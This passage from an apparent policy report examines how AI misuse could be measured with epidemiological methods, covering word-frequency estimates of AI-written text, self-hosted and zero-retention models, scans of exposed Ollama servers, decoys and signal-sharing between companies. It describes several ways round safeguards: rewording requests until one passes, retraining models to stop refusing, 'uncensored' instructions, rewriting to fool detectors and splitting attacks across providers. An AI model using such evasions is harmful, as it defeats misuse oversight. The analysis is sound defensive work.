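| Figure to publish | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Active accounts, by product | Bans per 100,000 accounts, and a check on whether misusers favour a particular product |
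| Conversations and tool calls | Misuse per million uses, so that growth in use doesn't look like growth in misuse |
| Accounts that investigators reviewed, and why | The share of reviews that find misuse, and whether more searching explains a rise |
| Share of staged misuse that each classifier version catches | A rough correction of case counts for changes in detection |
| Random conversations reviewed, and cases found | An estimate of prevalence that includes misuse the classifiers missed |

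The number of accounts reviewed would be easy to publish and would help explain changes in the number of hackers found. Suppose investigators review 10,000 accounts and find 300 hackers, then review 20,000 in the next half-year and find 600. The number found has doubled, but the share of reviewed accounts that belong to hackers is still 3%, so the extra reviews may explain the whole increase. Health agencies track the share of tests that are positive for the same reason. The comparison works only if investigators choose accounts in a similar way each time.

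The numerator and denominator also have to cover the same population. If a provider bans 10 million fake accounts before they send a message, it shouldn't divide that number by the number of accounts that used the model. It would be better to count only banned accounts that had sent at least one message, and to report linked accounts both individually and as a single operation. It would also be better to separate bans by type of violation, so that hacking cases aren't hidden among millions of bans for spam or for logging in from the wrong country.

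*Toward AI epidemiology* proposes a more ambitious denominator, a standard record of every interaction between professionals and AI systems, including the uneventful ones. The proposal covers only regulated settings such as hospitals and banks, where a named expert reviews the AI's advice. The record could show how often that advice goes wrong, but it would not cover people who use an ordinary chatbot under a false name.

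Companies that don't want competitors to know how many active accounts they have could publish the rate without the total, as OpenAI did for users in distress, and let an auditor check the calculation. Even a rate for each half of the year and a note of when the classifiers changed would have made the rise from 33% to 56% in the study of banned hackers much easier to interpret.

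## Estimating AI-written text without judging single documents

Every figure a provider could publish about misuse depends on its own logs, which outsiders can't see. But outsiders can see much of the text that people write with AI and then publish, post or send. Since 2024, researchers have used word frequencies to estimate a single percentage for how much of a large collection of documents AI wrote. This is probably the closest counterpart to wastewater testing that already works outside the AI companies. It doesn't require any provider's cooperation or identify anyone. It can also pick up text from models that people run themselves. Researchers otherwise look for those models by scanning the internet for exposed servers.

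Running a detector on each document and counting the positives can give a misleading estimate because detectors make systematic mistakes. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven widely used detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the essays as AI-generated.

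### From one word to a whole vocabulary

Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of human-written sentences and 3% of AI-written ones, and an analyst finds it in 0.39% of the sentences in a new collection. If a is the share of sentences that AI wrote, then

0.39% = (1 − a) × 0.1% + a × 3%

so a = (0.39 − 0.1)/(3 − 0.1) = 10%.

The analyst still can't tell whether AI wrote a particular sentence. In a million sentences, the word would appear in 3,000 of the 100,000 AI-written ones and 900 of the 900,000 human-written ones. Almost a quarter of the sentences with the word would be human-written, and 97% of the AI-written sentences would not contain it.

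An estimate based on one word is also rough. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, the word would appear about 39 times, so the 10% estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) therefore used every adjective except technical terms. They studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference or journal.

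Their human reference sample came from reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, between 2018 and 2022. For the AI sample, they gave GPT-4 the papers and instructions for writing a review. They then calculated the share of sentences in each sample that contained each adjective. The software uses these shares to calculate the probability of any sentence x under the human distribution, P(x), and under the AI distribution, Q(x). To get P(x), it takes the human share for every adjective in the sentence and one minus the human share for every adjective missing from it, then multiplies them all together. Q(x) works the same way with the AI shares.

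The researchers treat the new collection as a mixture, (1 − a)P + aQ, and choose the value of a that makes the observed sentences most probable. In practice this means maximising

L(a) = Σ log[(1 − a)P(xᵢ) + aQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. A sentence that is much more probable under Q pulls the estimate up, and one that is more probable under P pulls it down. The formula assumes that adjectives appear independently of each other, which isn't quite true, so the method needs testing on text whose origin is known.

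### Tests on known mixtures

Liang and colleagues mixed, in proportions they chose, human reviews from before ChatGPT's release with reviews written by GPT-4. The table compares the true AI share with two estimates, one using GPT-4's writing as the AI reference and the other using writing from the older GPT-3.5.

| True AI share | Estimate with GPT-4 reference | Estimate with GPT-3.5 reference |
|---|---|---|
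| 0% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 14.7% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 28.9% |

With the matching reference, the estimates were within two percentage points of the true value. The best detector that judges texts one at a time was off by up to 6.2 points. But the method found some AI writing even where there was none, and a mismatched reference made the estimates too high throughout.

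### What the method found in peer reviews

The estimated share of AI-written sentences in ICLR reviews rose from 1.6% for the 2023 conference, whose reviews predate ChatGPT, to 10.6% for 2024. At EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, the estimate was 16.9%. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature portfolio showed no significant sign of AI use, with estimates of 1.0% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023.

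The estimates measure how much text AI substantially rewrote or generated. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely changed, but the method did detect reviews that AI had expanded from a human's outline. The method can also compare groups of reviewers. At ICLR 2024, the estimated AI share was 13.3% among reviewers who never replied to the papers' authors and 3.6% among those who replied at least four times.

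These levels depend on the reference sample. With GPT-3.5 as the reference, the ICLR estimate rises to 16.3% and the EMNLP estimate to 24.0%. Liang and colleagues consider their findings robust because the trend is the same, which is fair, but the levels are about 50% higher. *Beyond Via* (2026) describes how each model's word preferences also vary with the prompt, and treats the text as a mixture of human writing and several AI sources. That should help, though an analyst still has to guess which models and prompts people use.

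The method can mathematically be applied to one person's text. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) classified a document as AI-assisted if its estimated AI share was above 15%. By this rule, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at the latest ICLR they studied were classified as AI-assisted. Such labels are much less reliable than an average over thousands of documents, because a single document contains few words. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, a similar word-based method estimated an average AI share of 14.9% for human-written texts. The error may be smaller for conference reviews, but an error of that size would put an ordinary human-written review almost at the 15% threshold.

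### Excess words, modelled on excess deaths

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by comparing all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they didn't have to rely on doctors to identify every COVID-19 death. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to words in biomedical abstracts in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, then measured how far its actual frequency exceeded that projection. The method needs no sample of AI writing, so researchers don't have to choose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate one.

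"Delves" was 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts from 2024. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that AI had processed at least 4.5% of all abstracts that year. The true share should be higher, because many AI-processed abstracts don't contain "potential" or would have contained it anyway. Using groups of words gives a higher minimum. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), concludes that AI processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and 40% in some subgroups.

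New research topics also create excess words, such as "Zika", which was 40 times as common as expected in 2017. But the excess words of earlier years were mostly nouns related to a subject, while those of 2024 were mostly stylistic verbs and adjectives, a difference that a new disease would not explain.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) turned this minimum into an estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI assistance. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected without AI. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the AI-assisted share would be (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%. Because some don't, the true share must be higher. The researchers therefore counted abstracts with at least one word from a long list, since nearly every AI-assisted abstract should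 contain one. If the list is too long, however, nearly every abstract written without AI also contains one, and the estimate becomes unstable.

They applied this to almost 1.2 million open-access papers. By December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance. Among passages of about 250 words, the share was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much lower figure. In papers from the same public archive, the average "AI-writing fraction" rose from 5% in 2021, when it should have been close to zero, to 19% in 2025. The two results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues measure how much of each paper resembles AI writing, while Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if any part of it does.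 Most papers could contain some AI wording even if AI did not write most of the text.

The weak point of the 89% figure is the human baseline, which the researchers extended three years beyond the last data free of ChatGPT's influence. Their simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it assumed that human word use had not changed. People may have started to imitate AI's style or to avoid words associated with it. In the researchers' comparison of countries, 95% of 2025 papers contained a word from the list, and the estimated AI share was 68%. This implies that they expected about 84% of human-written papers to contain one of the words. If changes in human word use had raised that figure to 90%, the estimated AI share would be only 50%.

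Tests on older text can't rule this out. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) checks for excess words in 2022 abstracts, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, so any excess there is a false positive. The check can reveal problems with the method up to 2022, but not imitation that began later. Surveys provide some independent support. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one in which more than 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI to help with writing.

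### How a single baseline distorts comparisons

Some people wrote in what now looks like an AI style long before AI did. Wu and Yao measured the effect of this in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (May 2026). They divided journal papers into 234 groups, one for each combination of 18 countries or regions and 13 fields. From each group they took up to 2,000 papers published in 2020 and had GPT-4o mini rephrase the abstracts. They then built a pair of human and AI reference distributions for each group, and another pair for all the groups pooled together.

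Both versions should have found almost no AI writing in papers from 2021. The pooled version gave an average of 4.4%, but the error varied widely by country and field. It was about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia, and below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and management, and also in the arts, humanities and education. Separate baselines left the average about the same but cut the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6.

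The same distortion affects comparisons of 2025 papers. The pooled baseline overstated AI use in the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries relative to other groups, and to a lesser extent in China. It understated AI use in Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. Among fields, it overstated AI use in economics, psychology and computer science, and understated it in mathematics and biomedicine. Wu and Yao don't claim that their separate baselines are free of bias, but the 2021 test is good evidence that those baselines are better than the pooled one.

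CDC's wastewater index deals with a similar problem by comparing each treatment plant with its own past, as the excess-word method does when analysts apply it to one country at a time. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI assisted 28% of British papers in 2025 and 85% of South Korean ones. A difference in style that already existed in 2022 can't explain that gap by itself. But that difference makes the British estimate less precise, because 91% of British papers already contained a listed word in 2022, which left little room for an increase.

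Anyone monitoring scams would need the same precaution. A pooled baseline could make one country's fraudsters look like heavy AI users because they had always written formal English.

### From AI use to AI misuse

None of these estimates measures misuse. A researcher who uses AI to correct their English is not harming anyone, and most other AI-written text is probably harmless too. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which AI wrote 200,000, including 200 scams. A perfect estimate of the AI share would be 20%, and it would rise only to 20.02% if the number of AI-written scams doubled.

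The method is more useful when everything in the collection is already harmful, because the AI-written share then shows how much offenders use AI to write. Phishing feeds, which collect fraudulent messages, are one possible source. Sampling them is like testing sewage at an airport instead of at a city's main treatment plant.

Malicious email provides the best example so far. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how the security company worked with Columbia University and the University of Chicago to study unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers ran detectors on individual emails, but used emails from before ChatGPT's release to measure how often the detectors were wrong. They conservatively estimated that by April 2025, AI was generating at least 51% of spam. For business email compromise, in which a criminal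 typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, the figure was 14%.

These figures show that offenders have adopted AI, but not that AI has increased the harm. The number of spam emails could have stayed the same while software replaced human writers. According to Columbia Engineering, the lead author said attackers mainly use AI to improve their language rather than change their strategy. Better language may still deceive more people. To find out whether harm has increased, researchers would need the total number of emails and the money lost, as well as the AI share.

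Scam reports from the public are harder to use. Liang's dissertation found growing AI use in consumer complaints, which suggests that people who report a scam may also use AI to describe it. An analyst would have to separate the scammer's message from the victim's account, because victims' use of AI could otherwise raise the estimate. Malware collections may lack much of the stylistic evidence, because programmers usually distribute malware in compiled form, which removes comments and often variable names.

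### A reference sample of the harmful kind

Phishing emails differ from ordinary email whether a person or an AI writes them, so the human reference must also be phishing. Suppose "kindly" appears in 0.5% of sentences in ordinary human email, 2% of those in human-written scams and 3% of those in AI-written scams. An analyst who used ordinary email as the human reference would estimate the AI share of an entirely human-written feed of scams at (2 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5), or 60%. Scams from before November 2022 would be a much better reference, though their subjects will become dated.

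The AI reference is harder to obtain. Commercial models often refuse to write scams, and a model that researchers can get to write them may not be the one criminals use. The comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that this mismatch matters. Providers could help because they already have real examples. The fake dating apps that Anthropic discovered, for example, would supply millions of messages of one kind. A provider could release the word frequencies from such cases without the messages or the accounts behind them.

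Both references also need regular updates because new models write differently. Offenders can also change their style on purpose. In Liang's tests, detectors flagged up to 100% of AI-written college application essays, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in more literary language. Similar rewriting would probably also defeat methods based on word frequencies, so a drop in the estimated share of AI-written messages in a phishing feed might only mean that scammers had changed their prompts.

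### Why small shares disappear

Even with good references, the method can't measure a very small share. Liang and colleagues prove that, if P and Q are known exactly, the error is unlikely to exceed a limit proportional to

1/(a(1 − a)√n)

where n is the number of documents or sentences. This limit is about 90 times as wide for a share of 0.1% as for one of 10%. Keeping it equally narrow would take about 8,000 times as much text. The formula describes a worst case, and real random errors may be far smaller.

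The larger problem is that P and Q are never known exactly, and more text would not fix that. For reviews from NeurIPS, another AI conference, the estimated AI share was 1.7% in 2019, 1.4% in 2020, 1.6% in 2021 and 1.9% in 2022, although all the reviews were written before ChatGPT existed. An analyst could subtract the average of about 1.7%, but the false reading rose by half a percentage point between 2020 and 2022. A shift of that size would hide the appearance of AI-written scams that made up 0.1% of a collection, even with a billion sentences.

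Sewage tests can detect much smaller traces than word frequencies can, because a well-chosen stretch of poliovirus RNA appears in almost nothing else, whereas every word that AI favours also appears in human writing. In this respect, word frequencies are more like the searches behind Google Flu Trends, which healthy people also made, than like a PCR test.

### A signal that follows the harm

Sewage can reveal an infection before anyone feels ill, but a phishing email enters a feed only after a criminal has sent it, and sometimes after a victim has paid. Analysis adds more delay. Barracuda published its results in June 2025, two months after the last emails in the study, and Holzwarth and colleagues published their December 2025 estimate in August 2026. An email security company could shorten this second delay by running the analysis daily, but it would still be counting messages that someone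 had already sent.

A late signal can be useful if the same technique continues to spread. If the share of invoice-scam emails written by AI rose from 5% to 30% over a few months, banks could warn their customers that good spelling no longer suggests an honest sender. They could do this without knowing who sent the emails or which model wrote them. But many serious kinds of misuse leave no text to collect. For example, someone who asks a model how to make a poison may never publish or send the answer.

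## Self-hosted models that no company logs

Someone who asks a model on their own computer how to make a poison may leave no public text and no record at any AI company. Monitoring usage logs depends on a provider that receives every request and can keep a copy. When people run models themselves, no provider receives their requests, and some companies that host models now keep few records or none.

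### How a model runs without its developer

The developer of an open-weight model releases the files that contain its parameters. A user downloads them once and runs the model with a program such as Ollama on a home computer, an office server or a rented machine. Prompts and answers then pass only between the user and that machine. The developer may know how many people downloaded the files, but it can't see their prompts, ban them or take the model back. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

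Many customers pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them, and the host can keep logs and look for misuse much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But a user banned by one host can go to another, or download the same model and run it themselves.

### Three months behind, or a year

The blind spot would matter less if open-weight models were much weaker than closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

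The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be larger in hacking. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) bases its 6-to-7-month estimate on a comparison of earlier closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best open-weight model on their cybersecurity index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The two teams used different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

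A model six months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A provider that monitors a new hacking ability in its own model may therefore have only about half a year before people can use a similar ability unobserved.

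Hardware adds to the delay for some users. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 GB even when compressed to four bits each, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for such a card match the best closed models within a year. A criminal group that can rent a large server can therefore run models closer to the frontier than a person with a gaming computer can.

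### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers use closed models on terms that leave few records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to its terms for developers in November 2026. Customers it approves can have their prompts and responses left out of these logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that software still checks this traffic but judges each interaction separately. The company keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. It can also require that a customer's flagged content be retained if it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it must first tell the customer in writing, which would alert the misuser if that was the customer.

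Anthropic normally deletes developers' prompts and outputs within 30 days, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* mentions agreements to keep nothing. Since June 2026, however, *Covered Models* has required Anthropic to keep this data for at least 30 days for its strongest models, including Fable 5.2, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets through, a pattern that software can't recognise if it checks each request alone.

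Banks and other regulated businesses found this rule difficult, and Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers to design an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the logs in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's software examines recent traffic there and sends any alerts to the customer, without Anthropic's staff having to read the conversations. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications.

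OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, except that OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert. OpenAI and Anthropic had opposite policies when Axios published *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) in August, but they have since moved closer together.

Customer-held logs should work well when a thief steals a bank's access key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. They work less well when the customer is the misuser, because Anthropic's alert would go to the suspect. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers still apply to such a customer and it can still enforce its rules. Neither company's announcement explains whether the software could link the parts of a campaign split across several customers who store their logs separately.

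Zero retention also makes misuse harder to measure. A provider can count how often its classifiers flag this traffic, but it can't later review a random sample for false alarms and misses. The provider would have to assume that the classifiers make the same errors as on ordinary traffic. This could be a poor assumption, because bank employees and students probably write very different prompts.

### Private inference

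With private inference, even the company that owns the computer is not supposed to be able to read the conversation. The method uses trusted execution environments, the sealed areas of a computer that Google uses to analyse phone transcripts. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a version for chatbots. The user's device and the sealed area agree on a secret key, and the chip proves that it is genuine and running in its protected mode. The device then sends encrypted messages, which are decrypted only inside the sealed area, where the model runs. With a medium-sized model and long inputs, this added less than 1% to the response time.

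Tinfoil sells this kind of service with open-weight models such as Kimi and GLM. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple and Meta have also built private clouds for some AI features, and OpenAI has described plans for one.

A host could run a misuse classifier inside the sealed area and release only an alert or a total with noise added. Private inference therefore doesn't rule out monitoring, but someone has to build it in. Customers who can inspect the code may prefer a service without monitoring.

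| How the model runs | Who can read the prompts | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service for developers | The provider | Logs for up to about 30 days |
| Zero retention | The provider's software, during the request | Almost no content |
| Customer-held logs | The customer and the provider's software | Logs in the customer's storage |
| Private inference | The user | Whatever the user keeps |
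| User's own machine | Whoever controls the machine | Whatever that person keeps |

### Scanning the internet for Ollama servers

Outsiders can see some self-hosted models because their owners leave them open to the internet. Ollama, a program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone connect. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, reports a search for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Over 293 days, the search recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

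Most of these servers appeared only briefly. About 36% of them, or 63,000, appeared once. Roughly 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each, averaging about 240 sightings per server, and accounted for 76% of all observations. The large total is a period prevalence, which in epidemiology means the number of cases present at any time during a period. The point prevalence, the number online on one day, is much smaller. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 on one day in September 2025.

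About half of those 21,100 servers may have been decoys set up to attract attackers. Many servers in Amazon's cloud offered an implausible number of other services, so Censys excluded every server with more than 45 services and was left with about 10,600. SentinelLABS doesn't describe a similar filter. Decoys tend to stay online, so any in its data would be especially common among the 23,000 persistent servers.

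The scan recorded each server's network and location, the models it offered and some of its settings. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, so most of the servers were probably running models far less capable than the best open-weight ones. The researchers couldn't classify the network type for about a sixth to a fifth of the servers, depending on the method, which makes it harder to find whoever is responsible for them.

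About 48% of the servers advertised the ability to make tool calls. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that owners have connected their models to other systems. That inference may be too strong, because Ollama's label describes what a model supports and appears even if the owner only chats with the model.

The researchers could not see what users asked, but they found 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell the model to ignore its safety training. This count is a minimum because the instructions on many servers weren't visible. The instructions are weak evidence of criminal intent, because people also remove safeguards to write fiction or test security.

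The scan detects exposed machines, which are not necessarily being misused. A student who changes the wrong setting could accidentally let a stranger use the machine for spam at the student's expense. In epidemiological terms, the scan counts people at risk of infection, not infections. It also misses careful attackers, who are the people of most concern. They would do at least one of three things that hide a machine from a scanner: keep Ollama's default setting, use a firewall or disconnect from the internet.

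### Decoy servers

Decoys can reveal behaviour that a scan can't. A researcher sets up a machine that looks like an exposed Ollama server, then records who connects and what they request. The server has no legitimate users, so every connection is unsolicited, but some visitors may be harmless. For example, Censys sent test questions to the 10,600 servers it had found, and about 1,500 answered. Any undetected decoys among the 10,600 would have recorded Censys as a suspicious visitor.

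GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported in January 2026 that its decoy Ollama servers had recorded about 91,000 attack sessions since October. Two internet addresses produced more than 80,000 of them in 11 days. Whoever used those addresses sent harmless questions to dozens of models, apparently to find servers that would give access to commercial models. A count of separate operations would be more informative than a count of sessions, as it would be for banned accounts.

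These results show that people look for AI servers to exploit, but less about what they would do after finding one. A decoy that returns canned answers will soon lose a real user, while one that runs a capable model may help that user commit a crime. Attackers can also look for signs of a decoy, as Censys did with its filter, and people with their own copy of a model have no reason to visit one.

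Decoys could help estimate roughly how many operations search for exposed servers. Suppose one network of decoys records 400 operations and another, run separately, records 300, with 60 appearing in both. The second network caught 60 of the first network's 400, or 15%. If its 300 are also 15% of all operations, the total is about 2,000. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, when several incomplete lists record cases of the same disease. It assumes that the two networks catch operations independently, but attackers who are good at recognising decoys will avoid both, so the estimate would probably be too low.

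### Routing services

A routing service lets customers use many companies' models through one account. It could observe whether a user whom one model refuses sends the same request to another, which no single provider can do. Anthropic inferred such a switch when Zhipu stopped copying Fable, but a router could measure switching directly across thousands of accounts.

*State of AI* (2025), a study by the routing service OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic, and role-play made up more than half of open-weight use. The study describes ordinary use, so it does not estimate misuse.

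Router data mainly covers developers and enthusiasts who want to compare models or switch between them. Large companies often buy directly from a provider, and people who run models at home don't appear in it. Routers also handle only part of the hosted traffic. Someone misusing a model can avoid a monitored router by going straight to a host, though this is less convenient.

### Volunteered conversation logs

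Researchers can also ask people to share their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, many of them open-weight, from a free public website. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 5% of the conversations. *WildChat* (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish users' conversations, and automated filters rated more than 10% of users' messages toxic. Such filters flag sexual content and insults as well as dangerous requests, so neither figure is a misuse rate. Both collections came from websites that the researchers ran, not from people's own machines.

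The datasets show that people will write offensive things even when they have agreed to publication, but someone planning an attack has a much stronger reason not to share their logs. Suppose a million people run models at home and 1,000 of them are misusers. If 5% of the ordinary users share their logs but only 0.1% of the misusers do, researchers receive logs from 49,950 ordinary users and one misuser. They would estimate a rate of about one in 50,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not correct the estimate, just as adding similar clinics to ILINet does not remove its bias.

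Volunteered logs are more useful for improving detectors. They show how ordinary people use open-weight models, including for fiction and security work that a classifier might mistake for misuse. Researchers outside the AI companies can also study these logs.

### Sampling without a complete list

Sampling is more necessary for self-hosted models than inside a provider, but less reliable. A provider can draw conversations at random from a complete record and calculate the margin of error. Nobody has a list of self-hosted models to sample from at random, and each of these sentinels misses people who have reason to hide. Influenza clinics also miss many patients, but not because people with influenza avoid clinics that report to CDC.

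The available figures mostly describe servers, visitors and ordinary use. Neither the scan nor the decoy results can support even a rough estimate of the share of self-hosted use that is harmful. Evidence from victims and the wording of scam messages can cover crimes committed with these models, but it arrives after the harm and usually can't show which model the criminal used.

Hosts of open-weight models are probably the best place to begin measuring. They serve many customers, and any host that keeps readable logs could review random samples, as OpenAI or Anthropic can. If several hosts used the same definition of misuse, they could compare their rates with those of closed models and check whether misuse on their own services rises after a closed provider tightens its safeguards. These samples would still miss people who run models at home, but the hosts would at least know the total usage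 behind their rates.

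## Sharing signals between AI companies and governments, and acting on them

Even if every provider and host reviewed its own traffic carefully, each would see only part of an attacker's activity. Suppose an attacker divides 20 conversations evenly among four companies. As in the earlier example, 40% of attack conversations and 5% of harmless ones get a moderately high suspicion score. A single company with all 20 conversations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least five such scores. A company that has only five conversations and raises the alarm at three such scores would have a 32% chance of noticing the attack. The chance that at least one of the four companies notices is 78%, but the chance that all four do is only 1%, so the attacker can almost always continue somewhere.

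A user banned by one AI company can open an account with a competitor. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, therefore argues for central reporting that would alert other developers.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs the main channel for sharing signals between AI companies. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the four founders plus Amazon and Meta as participants. The developers of the leading Chinese open-weight models are not among them.

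According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as a new jailbreak.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

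Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a classifier or test a model.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on biology and hacking requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. It planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum and to build channels to governments. The report doesn't give figures for how many warnings members sent or how quickly others acted on them, so it is hard to tell how much difference the agreement has made.

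Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation campaigns. Sharing makes sense here because a copier who gives up on one company's model may switch to another's, as Zhipu did. But distillation directly threatens the companies' own business, and they may have less reason to share evidence of fraud against other people.

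Sharing a known jailbreak helps each company find it in its own logs. The closest equivalent in public health is laboratories sharing a virus's genetic sequence so that others can test for it. But none of the three categories covers how much misuse a company found, how much traffic it searched, or how much misuse it probably missed.

### Reporting that the law requires

State law requires doctors to report measles cases and specifies when and to whom. The Forum's members decide for themselves what to share, and they share it with competitors.

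The nearest equivalent for AI companies in the US is a federal law that requires online services that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. The law doesn't require companies to look for the material, and de Mello Barreto warns that a duty only to report may encourage some companies not to look. This is less of a problem in medicine, because sick people usually want a diagnosis.

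Newer laws specifically cover advanced AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the deadlines in California's law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces New York's rules. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

| Arrangement | What must or may go in a report | Deadline | Recipient |
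|---|---|---|---|
| US notifiable diseases | Each case of a listed disease | Depends on the disease | Local or state health department |
| Child abuse material (US) | Material that the company finds | As soon as reasonably possible | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
| Forum agreement | Whatever a member chooses within three categories | None announced | Other members |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
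| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |

The incident rules in the three AI laws cover serious events and don't require companies to report trends in misuse. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures people or causes major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably not have qualified, even if the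 law had been in force at the time, and neither would a network of fake dating apps.

Under the EU's broader definition, a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights can each be a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. But a provider whose classifiers catch twice as many attempted frauds as last year has no incident to report unless serious harm follows. The EU Act has separate rules on monitoring high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

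California must publish an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The threshold for a critical safety incident is high, so there may be too few to show a trend. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

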